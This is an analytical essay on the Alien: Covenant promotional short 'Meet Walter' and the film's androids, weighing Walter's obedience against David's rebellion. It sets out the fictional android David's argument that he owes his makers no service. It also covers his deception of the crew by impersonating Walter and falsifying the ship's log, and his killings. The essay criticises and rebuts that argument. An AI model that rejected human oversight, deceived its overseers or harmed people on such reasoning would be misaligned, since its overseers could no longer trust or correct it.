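# "Meet Walter" (2017), the Alien: Covenant short about an obedient android

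## The short film and its advertising campaign

"Meet Walter" is a promotional film of about two and a half minutes, which 20th Century Fox released on 10 March 2017, two months before the science-fiction horror film *Alien: Covenant* reached cinemas. It is styled as an advertisement from the fictional corporation Weyland-Yutani for its newest android, Walter, with the slogan "Created to serve". In the Alien films, companies build and sell these humanlike machines, which are called synthetics. Michael Fassbender plays Walter in both the short and the feature. In the feature he also plays David, an older model whose line the company withdrew because it was considered too human.

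The series began in 1979 with Ridley Scott's *Alien*, in which a parasitic creature kills a spaceship's crew one by one while Ash, a crew member who is secretly an android, protects the creature on the company's orders. Scott returned to the series in 2012 with *Prometheus*, which introduced the android David. *Alien: Covenant* is its sequel. Much of the audience in 2017 therefore had reason to distrust Walter, a Weyland-Yutani android, before seeing the short.

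### Who made it

Luke Scott directed the short, but people often credit it solely to his father, Ridley Scott, who directed the feature and whose name led the publicity. The credits printed by the trade publication SHOOTonline list Ridley Scott under 3AM, a film marketing agency, only for "concept." Chris Eyerman was 3AM's creative director, and RSA Films, Ridley Scott's company for commercials, produced the short. The clients were Fox and the chip maker AMD, which brought its own marketing agency, 48 Communications.

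Luke Scott directed several shorts of this kind, including "The Last Supper", another prologue to *Alien: Covenant*, and pieces for *The Martian* and *Blade Runner 2049*. In *Luke Scott*, an interview with him, Seckler (2017) calls the form the "in-world short", an expensive piece of original film that teases out the story of a feature. Scott told Seckler that commercials had taught him brevity and how to get "in and around a situation without having to explain the whole thing", an approach reflected in "Meet Walter", which explains almost nothing.

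The short premiered at the South by Southwest festival in Texas, before a screening of the original *Alien*. Ridley Scott and Fassbender were due to attend, according to The Drum's *Michael Fassbender stars in Alien: Covenant short 'Meet Walter'* (2017). Fox put the short on YouTube straight afterwards.

### What happens in it

In a bare laboratory, two masked technicians attach a head to a torso on a table and fill the body with fluid, as Howell describes in *Meet Walter* for Space.com. They then draw a protective cover over it. At some point before the android wakes, they push an AMD microchip into the back of his head. LS:N Global's *Androids' dream of stealth marketing* treats this moment as the centre of the advertisement. The technicians leave the body under its cover overnight, which the reviewer at Epicstream found the creepiest part and compared to leaving dough to rise. When they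 lift the cover, the body has skin and Fassbender's face. They run their last checks, he gives his name, and the slogan appears: "The all-new Walter. Created to serve."

AvP Galaxy (2017), a fan site, collected Luke Scott's remarks on Walter's design from an interview with the magazine Fast Company. The designers had wanted something red and fleshy inside the body, but Scott insisted on white fluid because Ash had bled a milky liquid in Alien (1979) and the new model had to belong to the same family. Scott had also wondered whether a Walter should grow in an artificial womb, or whether the company should make him as an adult and load the information through the AMD chip. He settled on an adult with a 3D-printed exoskeleton, so Walter has no childhood. Scott switched from "he" to "it" while discussing the question: "or is he—is it—created as an adult version".

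Asked his name, Walter answers "We are Walter". In the 2012 advertisement, David had answered the same question with just "David". *Alien: Covenant 'Meet Walter' full viral video and website released!*, on the fan site Weyland Uplink, remarked on Walter's wording. Readers of the site suggested that it referred to a network of Walters or a hive mind, or hinted that David and Walter serve one purpose. A more ordinary explanation seems more likely, that he speaks for a product line. Karl Stewart, the president of 48 Communications, described him to Fast Company in much the same way, as "one of many" who happens to be the one on screen. An individual would not call himself "we". The pronoun is slight evidence, but the short offers almost nothing else about how Walter regards himself.

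### The small print and the website

Text runs along the bottom of the screen, as in an American commercial for prescription medicine. According to mxdwn's transcription, buyers must pass a "matchmaking interview" and a DNA screening, and people with genetic abnormalities may fail the safety certification. There are "no refunds after consciousness imprint", and buyers who default on their payments permanently forfeit the rights to their own DNA.

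This is a fairly good joke about corporations, but all the conditions bind the customer, and none covers what Walter may do or how an owner would correct him or switch him off. The refund clause also removes the usual remedy for a faulty product at about the time an owner would first learn how this one behaves. The advertisement leaves "imprint" undefined. Weyland Uplink took it to mean that each unit develops a personality from the person it serves, which would make the Walters less uniform than "We are Walter" suggests.

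The short directed viewers to MeetWalter.com, which offered Walter for sale. The site advertised his advanced cognitive processing, self-regulating body, "biosocial compatibility" with his companions, and "emotional intelligence". Howell explains that this last term meant Walter senses other people's emotions but has none himself. According to the video's official description, reproduced in FlickDirect's *Alien: Covenant Meet Walter*, each model was "individually calibrated" to its owner's needs and preferences. Visitors could reserve a unit by connecting through Facebook. They received a confirmation code by e-mail and a delivery date in late April, along with a disclaimer that Walter was a fictional character and that they would not receive one. Fox also reserved the right to use their personal data to tailor the advertising they saw online unless they opted out, much as each Walter was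 supposedly calibrated to his owner.

The campaign was not quite consistent about how human Walter was. Publicity text reprinted by Critical Popcorn (2017) promised a "deeper understanding of human empathy" and a personality so developed that owners would start to wonder whether he was a person. Yet Anderton (2017) reported in *'Alien: Covenant': Apple Style Ad for Their Advanced Android Walter*, drawing on a colleague's visit to the film set, that in the story the company had built Walter without human emotions because of the trouble with David. Both claims can be true if Walter reads feelings and responds to them without having any, which is roughly what the website was selling.

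### What the makers wanted from it

Eyerman told The Drum, in remarks also quoted by AvP Galaxy, that the idea began with a new synthetic and the problem of making it seem real. He wanted a technology partner who could "add some credibility and authenticity", and AMD became that partner. In the story, AMD's Ryzen and Radeon processors power Walter's intelligence, but eTeknix's *Alien: Covenant's Android Powered by AMD Ryzen and Radeon* pointed out that the link was purely promotional and that the filmmakers did not use AMD's chips to bring Walter to life. Raymond Dumbeck, a marketing director at AMD, said that when the company heard about Walter, it "very quickly drew parallels" with technology it was already working on.

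Ridley Scott contributed a statement to the press release, which shots printed in full in *Twentieth Century Fox And AMD Partner On "Alien: Covenant"*. He said the partnership suited "our vision of the incredible potential of AI" and that AMD was "showcasing where the future of AI may well be heading". A director's praise for a sponsor in a press release is poor evidence of what he thinks, and Scott sounded much more wary in a featurette for Wired the same year.

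Besides the sponsorship, Eyerman wanted to make audiences feel something for the character before they saw the film, and to get them talking. *Walter 2.0 is on the way!* (Chris, 2017), a fan-site report on the making of the short, describes the campaign as a way to start conversations about whether such an android could exist and how people would cope with one as a personal assistant. Fandom's *Meet Walter*, an article in a fan-written encyclopedia, cites Eyerman's own page about the project for a further aim, to bring out the fundamental differences between Walter and David.

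In a teaser released a few days earlier, by contrast, Walter speaks a line from Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), warning the listener to learn from his example "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge". In the novel, Victor Frankenstein says this to an ambitious explorer after making a living creature and losing nearly everyone he loves to it. Because the teaser gives the line to a creation instead of its creator, it is unclear whose knowledge is dangerous. It could be the engineers' knowledge of how to build Walter, or whatever Walter himself may come to learn. IBTimes UK's *New Alien: Covenant teaser* reported that some fans were guessing that androids had created the alien creatures to wipe out another species. They were nearly right, but the android responsible was David.

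Stewart's defence of the partnership is harder to reconcile with the slogan. He spoke to Fast Company about the risk that AMD might suffer from its association with a series full of treacherous androids. He said his agency had judged the short a positive for AMD because its android, once awake, "makes its own decisions", and it did not matter whether the technology was good or bad.

A machine created to serve has to make some of its own decisions. A butler told to give eight guests dinner can choose the menu without being disobedient, and a Walter who adapts to his owner's preferences, as the website promised, must make similar choices. In this sense, the slogan and Stewart's remark are compatible. They conflict if Walter also decides what he is ultimately trying to achieve, or whether to serve at all, because the slogan then describes what the manufacturer hoped for and not the product.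 Stewart did not say which sense he meant, and quite possibly he meant only that Walter is clever. The short doesn't resolve the question, because in it Walter only lies still, passes his checks and gives his name. In the feature, David makes his own decisions in the stronger sense, so AMD's agency had described him, the discontinued model, better than Walter, apparently without intending to.

### The advertisement for David

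Fox had used the same device five years earlier in its campaign for *Prometheus*. That campaign included a complete company website for the fictional Weyland Corporation, Weyland-Yutani's predecessor, and a talk by its founder, Peter Weyland, set at a TED conference in 2023. It also included a commercial for the David 8 android, according to Love the Work (2013), an archive of advertising awards. The commercial, "Happy Birthday, David", imitated a corporate video and won several prizes from D&AD, a British design and advertising body. More than ten million people watched it on the website, according to D&AD's *Prometheus Viral 'David'*.

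"Meet Walter" grew out of the earlier film, which introduces a finished character. The later one mostly shows the android being manufactured, with the actor under a sheet or not yet present, and gives him almost nothing to say. Looper's *Meet Michael Fassbender's New Android In Alien: Covenant* considered it far more cinematic than its predecessor. It is also much less of a conversation. If the aim was to present Walter as the safer purchase, showing him on a production line made sense. The slogan's "all-new" fits less well because, as Fandom's article observes, Walter looks identical to David, and the plot of the feature depends on that resemblance.

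### How the press received it

Reviewers liked the short and found it disturbing. Howell called it "unsettling". Anderton found it haunting and thought it imitated an Apple product launch, down to the typefaces. kidsleepy (2017), a copywriter at the advertising trade site Adland, found it "delightfully creepy", including its use of Melanie De Biasio's song "I Feel You". The sponsorship did little harm to the short's reception. The Playlist's *Meet Michael Fassbender's Walter In New 'Alien: Covenant' Promo* remarked that collaborations between brands and blockbusters usually turn out goofy or garish, but that this one advertised AMD without feeling like an advertisement.

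Viewers' unanimous unease is a little curious, since nothing bad happens in the short. Some of it comes from the music, the masks and the sight of a headless body, but much of it comes from what viewers already believed about androids. Critical Popcorn found the short deeply disturbing because "we all know what the androids are capable of". One reader of Weyland Uplink, by contrast, took it as a sign that the company had "tightened its grip" on its androids after David. Both were reacting to the same few shots of a calm, well-mannered man, and the advertisement doesn't show which of them was right.

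### The plot of *Alien: Covenant*

*Alien: Covenant* opens with a prologue in which Peter Weyland talks with the newly made David about who creates whom. The main story is set in 2104, eleven years after *Prometheus*, aboard the Covenant, which is carrying some 2,000 sleeping colonists to the planet Origae-6. Walter is on watch when an accident damages the ship and kills its captain, Branson. Oram takes command and diverts to a nearer planet, the source of a strange signal, over the objections of Branson's widow, Daniels. Spores there infect two of the party, creatures burst out of their bodies, and Walter loses a hand protecting Daniels. David rescues the survivors. He has lived for years on the planet, which was inhabited by the Engineers, the species that made humankind. He killed them with their own weapon, also killed Elizabeth Shaw, the scientist who travelled there with him, and has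 been breeding ever more lethal creatures. He leads Oram to his death as a host for one of them. He then invites Walter to join him, and disables him when he refuses. Walter repairs himself and holds David off so that Daniels can escape. SF Encyclopedia's *Alien: Covenant* entry notes that their fight ends off-camera, so the audience does not see who wins. An android with one hand missing returns to the ship with Daniels and helps her and the pilot, Tennessee, get rid of a creature that has come aboard. As he is putting her to sleep for the rest of the voyage, she mentions the cabin that Branson had wanted to build. Walter knew about the cabin, but this android does not understand her, and as her pod closes she realises that he is David, who has cut off his own hand to pass for Walter. David enters a false report in the log and sets course for Origae-6, alone with the colonists.

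## What Walter's obedience consists of

Daniels trusts the android who closes her pod because, as far as she knows, he has looked after her since the accident. Obedience could explain everything the real Walter did for her, but so could loyalty, duty or affection, each of which would make him a rather different machine.

Obedience means doing what others have told you to do, or built you to do, whatever you would prefer. Loyalty attaches to a particular person or group and can outlast any orders, as when an aide goes on helping a politician who has lost office. Acting from duty means doing what you think your position requires, which for a soldier may include disobeying an unlawful order. Affection is caring how someone fares for their own sake. All four usually produce much the same behaviour, except when nobody is giving orders or the orders are bad, so the scenes on the planet are better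 evidence about Walter than anything in the advertisement.

Walter receives few explicit orders, so the definition of obedience has to include acting as he was designed to as well as following instructions. This definition is broad enough to cover a dishwasher, which also does what its makers built it to do, though nobody praises it for obedience. Calling Walter obedient is informative only if he could have wanted something else, and the people who made the film did not quite agree on whether he could.

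### The redesign

Walter tells David that the company made later models simpler because David's line disturbed people by being too human and thinking for itself. Christianity Today's *In 'Alien: Covenant,' the March of Progress Ends in Death* (2017) adds that the earlier androids expressed too much emotion. In Den of Geek's on-set interview, *Alien: Covenant – Michael Fassbender on Playing Two Roles*, Fassbender said David's programming was veering towards "ego, and vanity, and pride", which people found uncomfortable and not especially useful.

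These complaints are about David's manner. Walter says people disliked having David around, but doesn't mention anyone David had harmed. Nobody from the Prometheus had come home to report what David did there. A redesign that addressed the complaints would make an android easier to live with, and he might also be safer, though partly by luck.

The company also banned the later models from creating anything, even a simple tune. The film doesn't explain why in detail, but the reason is probably that David had bothered people by having tastes of his own, and an android who composes a tune is making something nobody ordered and shaping it by his own taste. The ban is much narrower than a ban on independent thought, since Walter still has to diagnose faults in the ship and decide whether a stranger is telling the truth.

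It is also unclear whether Walter is forbidden to create or unable to. The review *Alien: Covenant* (Doux Reviews, 2024) says that Walter cannot create and seems to have no interest in learning, whereas David talks as if Walter merely lacks permission. If Walter is unable to compose, his failure to do so is not obedience.

### What he does for the crew

Walter tends the ship while the crew sleeps and wakes them after the accident. On the planet, he puts himself between Daniels and a creature, which takes his hand. Nobody tells him to do this, and there would have been no time to. Fassbender described him to Den of Geek as "a very efficient butler/bodyguard/technician", and being wounded while protecting someone is part of a bodyguard's job. He may also be fond of her, but we can't tell from the injury.

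Walter does some things for Daniels that neither protect the ship nor carry out an order. He tells her that a certain spot would suit the cabin her husband had wanted. Doux Reviews takes this as a sign that he genuinely cares for her, more than for the rest of the crew, because he had no practical reason to say it. In a scene cut from the film, he also brings her cannabis while she is grieving.

But the company's website advertised Walter's ability to sense what people feel, and a well-made product with that ability would try to comfort a widow even if it felt nothing itself. Asked for Walter's concept of Daniels, Fassbender replied that Walter doesn't have one and is "just there to serve her", although she might invest feelings in him. He also told Entertainment Weekly, as Britt reports, that he wanted Walter to be "a blank canvas one can project things upon". If he succeeded, a viewer's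 impression of warmth is poor evidence that Walter feels any.

Fassbender's favourite comparison for Walter is Spock, the logical half-alien officer of *Star Trek*, and it helps his case less. Britt objects that Spock has feelings but controls them. A Walter who resembled Spock would be much closer to the one Doux Reviews describes.

### The flute lesson

In his candlelit quarters, David hands Walter a flute, apparently one David carved, and invites him to play. Den of Geek's *Prometheus and Alien*, an article on Ridley Scott's use of flutes, describes David guiding Walter's uncertain hand and telling him, "I'll do the fingering." Walter blows into the flute, and once he has managed some music, David tells him, "You have symphonies in you, brother," a line quoted in The New Republic.

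Walter accepts David's invitation to play the flute, although David has no authority to order him to. He may do so out of curiosity or politeness, or he may be humouring David to find out more about him. SF Encyclopedia quotes Walter offering to speak to David "brother to brother" when Daniels says that much about the place makes no sense. If he is investigating, he is still serving the crew while he plays.

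Whether Walter breaks the bar on creating depends on what counts as creating. A reviewer for the religion website Patheos, who greatly admires Walter, credits him with composing a tune at David's suggestion. That seems too strong, since David places Walter's fingers during the lesson. Walter goes further in the film's novelisation, where he later tries a piece of his own, dislikes it, and with Daniels's encouragement plays a melody that sends her to sleep. If the novel is a guide to the film, Walter is able to create but forbidden to, and he breaks the rule as a service to a tired crew member.

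### Duty or love

David asks Walter why he gave up his hand for Daniels and suggests it was love. Walter answers that it was duty, but David does not believe him.

"Duty" implies more than "obedience". Someone can obey an order and think it pointless, but someone who calls it a duty accepts that they ought to do it. Taken at face value, then, Walter's answer means he endorses his work. But his makers also gave him his vocabulary. An android designed to have no emotions would say "duty" if he felt nothing for Daniels, and might well say it if he did feel something, because he would have no other word for it. His answer therefore hardly helps us decide whether he feels anything for her.

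David is no more reliable as a witness, since he wants an ally and also professes to have loved Shaw, whom he killed and used in his experiments. Michael Wood, in *At the Movies*, his London Review of Books column, grants that David longs for love but thinks any he gives "can only be pathological, or murderous". Daniels was certainly better off with Walter, who claimed only to be doing his duty.

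### The wrong poet

"Ozymandias" (1818), by Percy Bysshe Shelley, describes the broken statue of a king in an empty desert. In the inscription, the king tells the mighty to look on his works and despair, but none of those works remain. David recites the poem over the city whose people he killed. As Wood points out, David reverses the poem's meaning by treating the desert as the achievement.

When the poem comes up again, Walter has already found Shaw's body and worked out what David did to the Engineers. He asks David who wrote the poem. David says Byron. Walter tells him it was Shelley, and adds that one wrong note in an orchestra "eventually destroys the whole symphony". John Logan, who rewrote the screenplay, told McKittrick in *We wanted to create a really frightening movie!* that he took "wicked satisfaction" in making a plot point depend on who wrote a poem.

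Without being asked, Walter tests David, draws a conclusion from the result and tells him so to his face. Plenty of sane people mix up Byron and Shelley, but an android with an excellent memory should not, and Fassbender noted that David had gone ten years without maintenance. Walter seems to regard David, a mass murderer, as a machine that needs servicing. Before the home release, AvP Galaxy guessed that one deleted scene would show Walter reporting his concern about David's "tangential thinking and lack of maintenance".

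Wood calls Walter's speech about the symphony "rather sanctimonious", which is fair. The image also suits him, because a good orchestral player keeps to the part that someone else has written. Yet in this speech, before David disables him, Walter thinks for himself more plainly than anywhere else in the film. Independent thought was one of the faults the redesign was meant to remove, but the company evidently could not build a useful android without leaving some of it in.

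### Whom he obeys

The advertisement offered each Walter to a private buyer, but this one has no such owner aboard. He works on a ship owned by his manufacturer, Weyland-Yutani, so the company has kept him for its own use and put him under the captain's command. Fassbender told Den of Geek in one answer that Walter serves "the ship and its crew" and in another that he serves Daniels, as if the two were the same.

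When Captain Oram orders the diversion to the unknown planet and Daniels objects, Walter goes along with Oram. Any special concern he has for Daniels does not lead him to side with her against her superior. The report that AvP Galaxy expected in the deleted scene would have followed the same chain of command, since Walter delivers it to Oram, Daniels and Lope, the head of security.

The manufacturer's authority differs from the captain's. The manufacturer barred Walter from creating and set his general purpose before he met any of the crew, and it does not need to be on board to enforce either. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) offers a way to separate the two kinds of authority. It argues that machines that work with people should sometimes refuse instructions, much as a guide dog refuses to lead its handler into traffic. The dog has a lasting goal, the handler's safety,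 and overrides a command that conflicts with it.

Mirsky argues that a machine can disobey even if its developers programmed the refusal, though some people object to this, because the disobedience concerns the machine's dealings with its user, "not its original developers". When the guide dog defies its handler, it is doing what its trainer taught it. Similarly, if Captain Oram had ordered Walter to abandon Daniels to the creature, and Walter had saved her anyway because the company built him to protect the crew, he would have disobeyed the captain while obeying the company.

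In the flute lesson, by contrast, Walter would break the developer's rule without defying any user if he composed anything. David's later invitation to join him is more drastic. On Mirsky's scale of machine autonomy, which runs from zero to five, a machine at level five has no human instructions to override, so it can disobey only by rejecting its mission. David has already done that, for his own reasons, and wants Walter to do the same. Walter's refusal is not disobedience, because David was never entitled to give him orders.

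What the film never shows is Walter refusing an order from the crew. Mirsky draws on an earlier model, developed with Peter Stone, of how a machine should decide when to do so:

1. It keeps its standing goals in view.
2. It interprets the immediate instruction.
3. It infers the plan behind the instruction.
4. It checks that plan against both the instruction's aim and the standing goals.
5. If they conflict, it proposes an alternative, asks for clarification or, where necessary, overrides the command.

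Oram's diversion was an obvious time for such a check. The standing goal was to deliver some 2,000 colonists safely, and Oram's plan risked them on a planet nobody had surveyed. Daniels raised the conflict, but Walter left the argument to her. He did have less warning than a guide dog that sees a car coming, because there was no sign of the spores.

A Walter who always put the company first would not necessarily be good for the crew either. Ash, in the 1979 film, obeyed the company perfectly. Fassbender said that Ash had a specific secret task, whereas Walter's programming has no such complications. That is reassuring about this Walter, but the company chose his programming without the crew's involvement.

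### Servant, slave or rebel

The Patheos review gives the most generous account of Walter's character, calling him the film's most admirable figure, a humble servant who keeps his covenant while David, consumed by pride, breaks his. It says, "David might demand homage. Walter would wash your feet." Much in the film supports this, above all Walter's lost hand. But the review also compares Walter with Christians whom God has given free will and who ought to serve, and the comparison works only if Walter has some choice in the matter. We admire humility in people partly because they could have been proud. In ComingSoon's *Michael Fassbender talks his new Alien: Covenant robot Walter*, Fassbender called Walter "much more of a servant without the ego", and if the company left the ego out, Walter has no pride to overcome.

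Wood doubts for related reasons that we should rush to admire Walter, "as the film seems to insist we should". David's objection is harsher, and The New Republic describes him as seeing in Walter "a tragic victim whose life is devoid of art". David is hardly impartial, but Logan's account of the redesign gives him some support. Explaining why people disliked the ambitious David, Logan told McKittrick, "We want our slaves to behave like slaves", and he called Walter "a scaled-down version of David". On this reading, Walter's good conduct is what remained after the company deliberately reduced a mind that could have made music.

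Whether barring Walter from creating wronged him depends on how many human traits he has left. Fassbender corrected himself on this, telling Den of Geek that the later models had "fewer of those human traits, or, well, none of them really". He also told M2's *COVER STORY* that the company had built them with less of David's humanity, then called Walter "very much a non-emotional robot". If Walter has none of those traits, he cannot feel frustration, and it makes little sense to pity him for it. If he has a few, David may be right that the bar on creating is cruel. The flute lesson and the remark about the cabin make it slightly more likely that he has a few.

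PopMatters' *An Android's Dream* goes further and sees Walter as "fighting against his programming to make sense of his role in this crisis". This reading is the hardest to support. Walter's hesitation over the flute fits it, but his largest decisions are all ones his makers would have wanted: he protects the crew, condemns David and declines to join him. Logan did intend David to tempt Walter. He summed up David's appeal as "Be more than your programming", and in his paraphrase David tells Walter that he has the elements of free will. Only someone capable of giving in can be tempted, so Walter's refusal would be a choice to serve and the best evidence for the Patheos reading, except that an android incapable of accepting would also have refused.

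## Creators and their creations in the film

Walter refuses David's invitation without answering the argument behind it. David believes that he and Walter owe humans nothing, mainly because of what he has seen of the people who made him.

### Three generations of makers

The Engineers made humankind, Peter Weyland made David, and David breeds the aliens. In *Prometheus*, an expedition learns that the Engineers had meant to wipe out humankind, but never finds out why. Weyland, old and dying, has secretly come along, hoping his makers can extend his life. David wakes the last Engineer at the site and speaks to him, and the Engineer tears off David's head and beats Weyland to death. Weyland says as he dies that there is nothing, and David's head answers, "I know."

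The Montreal Review's *Prometheus Redux* calls David a "third-generation Promethean figure", after the Titan who stole fire from the gods, because David wants the creative power of both his makers and their makers. *Arrival of the Fittest* (2016), an article on *Prometheus* in the journal Cultural Studies Review, traces the series' shift of focus from the monster to the creation of the monstrous. *Alien: Covenant* goes further in that direction by giving the aliens a creator, David, who can talk about his work.

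In "TED 2023", the conference talk from the *Prometheus* campaign, Weyland retells the Greek myth of Prometheus, lists humanity's inventions, and concludes that people who can build convincing androids are "the gods now". He still expects his own gods to do him a favour. Luke Scott also directed this short. Damon Lindelof, who wrote it with Ridley Scott, set the talk in Wembley Stadium because he thought a man with Weyland's ego would insist on a stadium. Weyland quotes *Lawrence of Arabia*, the film David later adores and imitates, so David may have got even his taste in heroes from his maker.

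### The order for tea

*Alien: Covenant* opens with David's first conversation, long before either mission. Weyland asks how he feels, and he answers, "Alive." They are in a large room overlooking a lake, among expensive objects. Film Colossus' *Literary analysis of Alien* lists a Steinway piano, a chair by Carlo Bugatti, Piero della Francesca's *Nativity* and Michelangelo's *David*. Livingstone, in The New Republic's *How the Androids Took Over the Alien Franchise*, notices that the room hides the statue's feet and head, which makes it look like "a beautiful but injured superman".

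When Weyland invites the android to choose a name, he looks at the statue of David and takes its name. Few people get to name themselves, but the android chooses from a collection that Weyland has bought. Weyland could have taken the choice as a warning, since the biblical David killed a giant and became a king.

Weyland then has David play the piano and lets him pick the music. David plays his own transcription of the gods' entry into Valhalla, from Wagner's *Das Rheingold*. The choice is very rude if David knows the whole opera, in which the chief god has tried to avoid paying the giants who built his castle, and one of the gods remarks as they enter it that they are hurrying to their end.

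After Weyland calls himself David's father, David asks, "If you created me, who created you?" Weyland says he hopes they will find out together. He calls all the art in the room meaningless beside the question of where people come from, and refuses to believe that humankind arose by chance. David answers courteously, "You seek your creator. I am looking at mine." He promises to serve Weyland, but points out that Weyland is human and will die, while David will not. Weyland tells him to bring the tea, and David does.

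Weyland has just called David "son", but he now pulls rank and gives him no reason to accept his place except that Weyland gives the orders. He could have asked what David thought followed from the difference between them, or whether he minded serving. Wood already sees an "incipient rebel" here, which may be premature, since David has just promised to serve and immediately keeps the promise.

Film Colossus contrasts Weyland, who doesn't know who made him and can't stop asking, with David, who knows who made him and why, finds the answer uninteresting, and turns to what he can make himself. Later, in *Prometheus*, David asks the archaeologist Charlie Holloway why people made him. Holloway says they did it because they could, and supposes it is good that David can't be disappointed.

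### David's case against serving

On the Engineers' planet, David tells Walter, "I was not made to serve. Neither were you." As history this is false. Wood points out that serving is precisely what David's designer made him for, and asks why else anyone would have made him. David presumably means that his makers' purpose does not bind him. He never sets out his reasons all at once, but they amount to roughly this:

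1. David is superior to humans, who age and die while he does not.
2. His makers are unworthy of him.
3. A superior being owes no service to unworthy makers.
4. David therefore owes humans no service.

David's superiority is less secure than he claims. Age will not kill him, but he needed a human, Elizabeth Shaw, to put him back together after he was torn in two in *Prometheus*. His memory has begun to fail, as Walter shows by correcting him about "Ozymandias". Walter also says he surpasses every earlier model in everything except creating. If a better being may disregard or replace a worse one, the company was entitled to replace David with Walter.

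It is also unclear why Weyland's mortality should affect what David owes him, since people have obligations to parents who will die. Stefan Bolea (2018), a philosopher writing in Philosophy Now, calls Weyland's mortality the crux of David's defiance. He argues that without the fear of death, nobody would feel inclined to play the "comedy of obedience". That may describe David's state of mind, but Walter still serves even though he will not grow old either. Weyland's death matters to David in a more practical way. When Shaw asks in *Prometheus* what will happen once Weyland is no longer around to program him, David says he supposes he will be free, and suggests that everyone wants their parents dead.

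David has a fair complaint against Weyland, who he says "was not entirely worthy of his creature". His complaint against humans in general is much weaker because of Shaw. He weeps as he tells Walter how she put him back together, and says he had never known such kindness from any human. By his own account, at least one human deserved something from him, yet he killed her. He first tells the crew that she died when their ship crashed. In "Advent", a short included with the home release, he says he had cleansed the planet as a gift to her so that they could build a second Eden, and she refused. He asks, "What choice did I have?" before explaining that he had to "salvage her parts".

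The Engineers had not made David, and nobody on their planet had asked him to serve. They had gathered below his ship when he released the pathogen, a weapon they had made, over their city. Antonio Sanna (2018), reviewing the film in The Irish Journal of Gothic and Horror Studies, thinks David's motive was personal revenge. An Engineer had beheaded David, but it was not one of those he killed here. David later plans to exterminate humankind, which weakens the possible defence that he saved it from a species that had planned much the same thing. In "Advent" he condemns the Engineers only for trying to undo their own creation.

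The Covenant's colonists have done even less to him, since they were asleep throughout. David calls humans a dying species and tells Walter, "They don't deserve to start again and I'm not going to let them." If humans are already dying out, he has little need to stop them. Even if his argument were sound, it would entitle him only to leave, not to kill anyone. But he can't do without humans, because the planet's wildlife was poor material for his experiments and human bodies were good material.

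One of David's earlier crimes, infecting Holloway in *Prometheus*, does not fit the story of rebellion well. Before he does it, Weyland, who is still in hiding, tells him to "try harder". Sanna rightly emphasises that David disobeys orders in that film and sacrifices people to his own curiosity. But with Holloway, he may also have been a diligent servant interpreting a vague instruction from a master who did not much care how he carried it out.

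David could have made a better argument without claiming to be superior to anybody. A couple who have a child because they need help on the farm aren't entitled to that child's labor for life. If David has wishes of his own, and contempt hurts him, he could say that his makers' plans give them no claim on him either. But Shaw could have said the same when she refused to join his Eden, and so could Walter when he refused to join David. David claims a right to refuse, yet he kills or disables others for exercising it.

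### Reigning in hell

Ridley Scott announced *Alien: Covenant* in 2015 as *Alien: Paradise Lost* before changing the title. In John Milton's epic poem *Paradise Lost* (1667), Satan rebels against God, loses the war in heaven, and takes revenge by corrupting Adam and Eve. Father Son Holy Gore's *Miltonic Creation & Destruction in ALIEN* (2018) also connects the film's sets to Milton, comparing the cathedral where David lives to John Martin's engraving of Satan enthroned on a globe.

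Milton's Satan says it is better to reign in hell than to serve in heaven. David turns this into a question for Walter: "Serve in heaven or reign in hell?" He has made the offer once before, then kissed Walter, told him that nobody will ever love him as much as he does, and stabbed him with the flute. By the time he asks again, Walter has repaired himself and is winning their fight, and David is reaching for a knife.

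David reaches for a knife as he asks Walter whether he would rather serve in heaven or reign in hell. The offer is a bad one even without the knife. David has killed the planet's people, so only his monsters are left to rule, and they belong to him. Walter would probably be serving David instead of a captain. Fanni suggests in *David, or The Modern Frankenstein* that David attacks Walter because he sees in him the compliant servant he dreads being himself.

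Milton's poem helps to explain David's pride and his objection to serving at all. Wood observes that David takes serving to mean being a servant or a slave, and does not consider serving a purpose or a nation. David's situation differs from Satan's, however. Satan can tell the other angels that nobody remembers being created, so perhaps they made themselves, whereas David met his maker in the first minute of his life. Satan also cannot win, because he rebels against an almighty God, while David's maker was an old man whom David only had to outlive.

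Alissa Wilkinson argued in Vox that the film was too muddled for its ambitious Satan allegory. In her reading, David has no real need to rebel because he knew from the start that he had already won, and he can create, as Satan never could, but uses the power only to destroy. Decent Films also criticized the "muddled religious allegory". Its review casts Walter, who loses to David, as a secondary and rather inferior version of Saint Michael, the archangel who fights Satan.

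A more sympathetic account in Bright Lights Film Journal contrasts the idealism of settlers bound for a new world with Milton's Lucifer. The comparison works best here, since Satan also travels to a newly made world to ruin its first inhabitants. The colonists planned to start again on Origae-6, but David intends to use them as raw material.

### Frankenstein and Ozymandias

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, which the campaign had already quoted, seems a closer model. Victor flees in disgust from the creature he has made, and later destroys the mate he agreed to make for it because he fears the pair would breed. Birth.Movies.Death's *Sympathy For The Devil* (2017), an admiring review, calls David the creature, Victor and Satan at once, and Fanni independently gives him the same three roles.

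Like Frankenstein's creature, David resents a maker who failed him. Bolea hears an echo of the creature's "You are my creator, but I am your master" in David's speech to Weyland. But Victor abandons his hideous creature, whom everyone shuns, while Weyland keeps David close, gives him Wagner and Michelangelo, and introduces him as the nearest thing to a son. David resents being both a son and a butler. The creature also wants a companion most of all and promises to leave humans alone if he gets one, whereas David had a companion in Shaw and killed her.

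In the role of Victor Frankenstein, David does what Victor most feared and brings a deadly new species into the world. Sanna calls it his "hideous progeny" and thinks David hates Weyland for denying him the capacity to reproduce. Unlike Victor, David is delighted with his creations, and he treats them with more care than most creators in the series show theirs. After one of the creatures beheads a crew member, he approaches it gently and tries to communicate, and he is furious when Oram shoots it.

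"Ozymandias" fits David less well. The king boasted of his own works, whereas David boasts over a city that others built. Fanni calls him an "unironic version" of the king, which is right about his pride. David also ignores the sculptor, whom the poem credits with seeing what the king was like and carving it into the face that survives. Graham Henderson, who introduced Fanni's essay on his Percy Shelley website, enjoyed the allusions but thought the film an "empty repository of romantic motifs". He argues that the film is nihilistic, while Shelley was a sceptic who hoped people could improve the world.

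### Nietzsche, and humans out of the picture

Bolea reads David mainly through the philosophers Friedrich Nietzsche and Emil Cioran. Nietzsche imagined the *Übermensch*, or overman, who would surpass ordinary humanity after people stopped believing in God. Cioran, a Romanian writer, described a bleaker figure, the "not-man", who has stopped being human without becoming anything nobler. Bolea considers the key scene to be David's meeting with the feeding creature, in which two kinds of not-men look at each other without a human mediating. He concludes that David is one of Cioran's "new gods", a created being who wants to create as God does.

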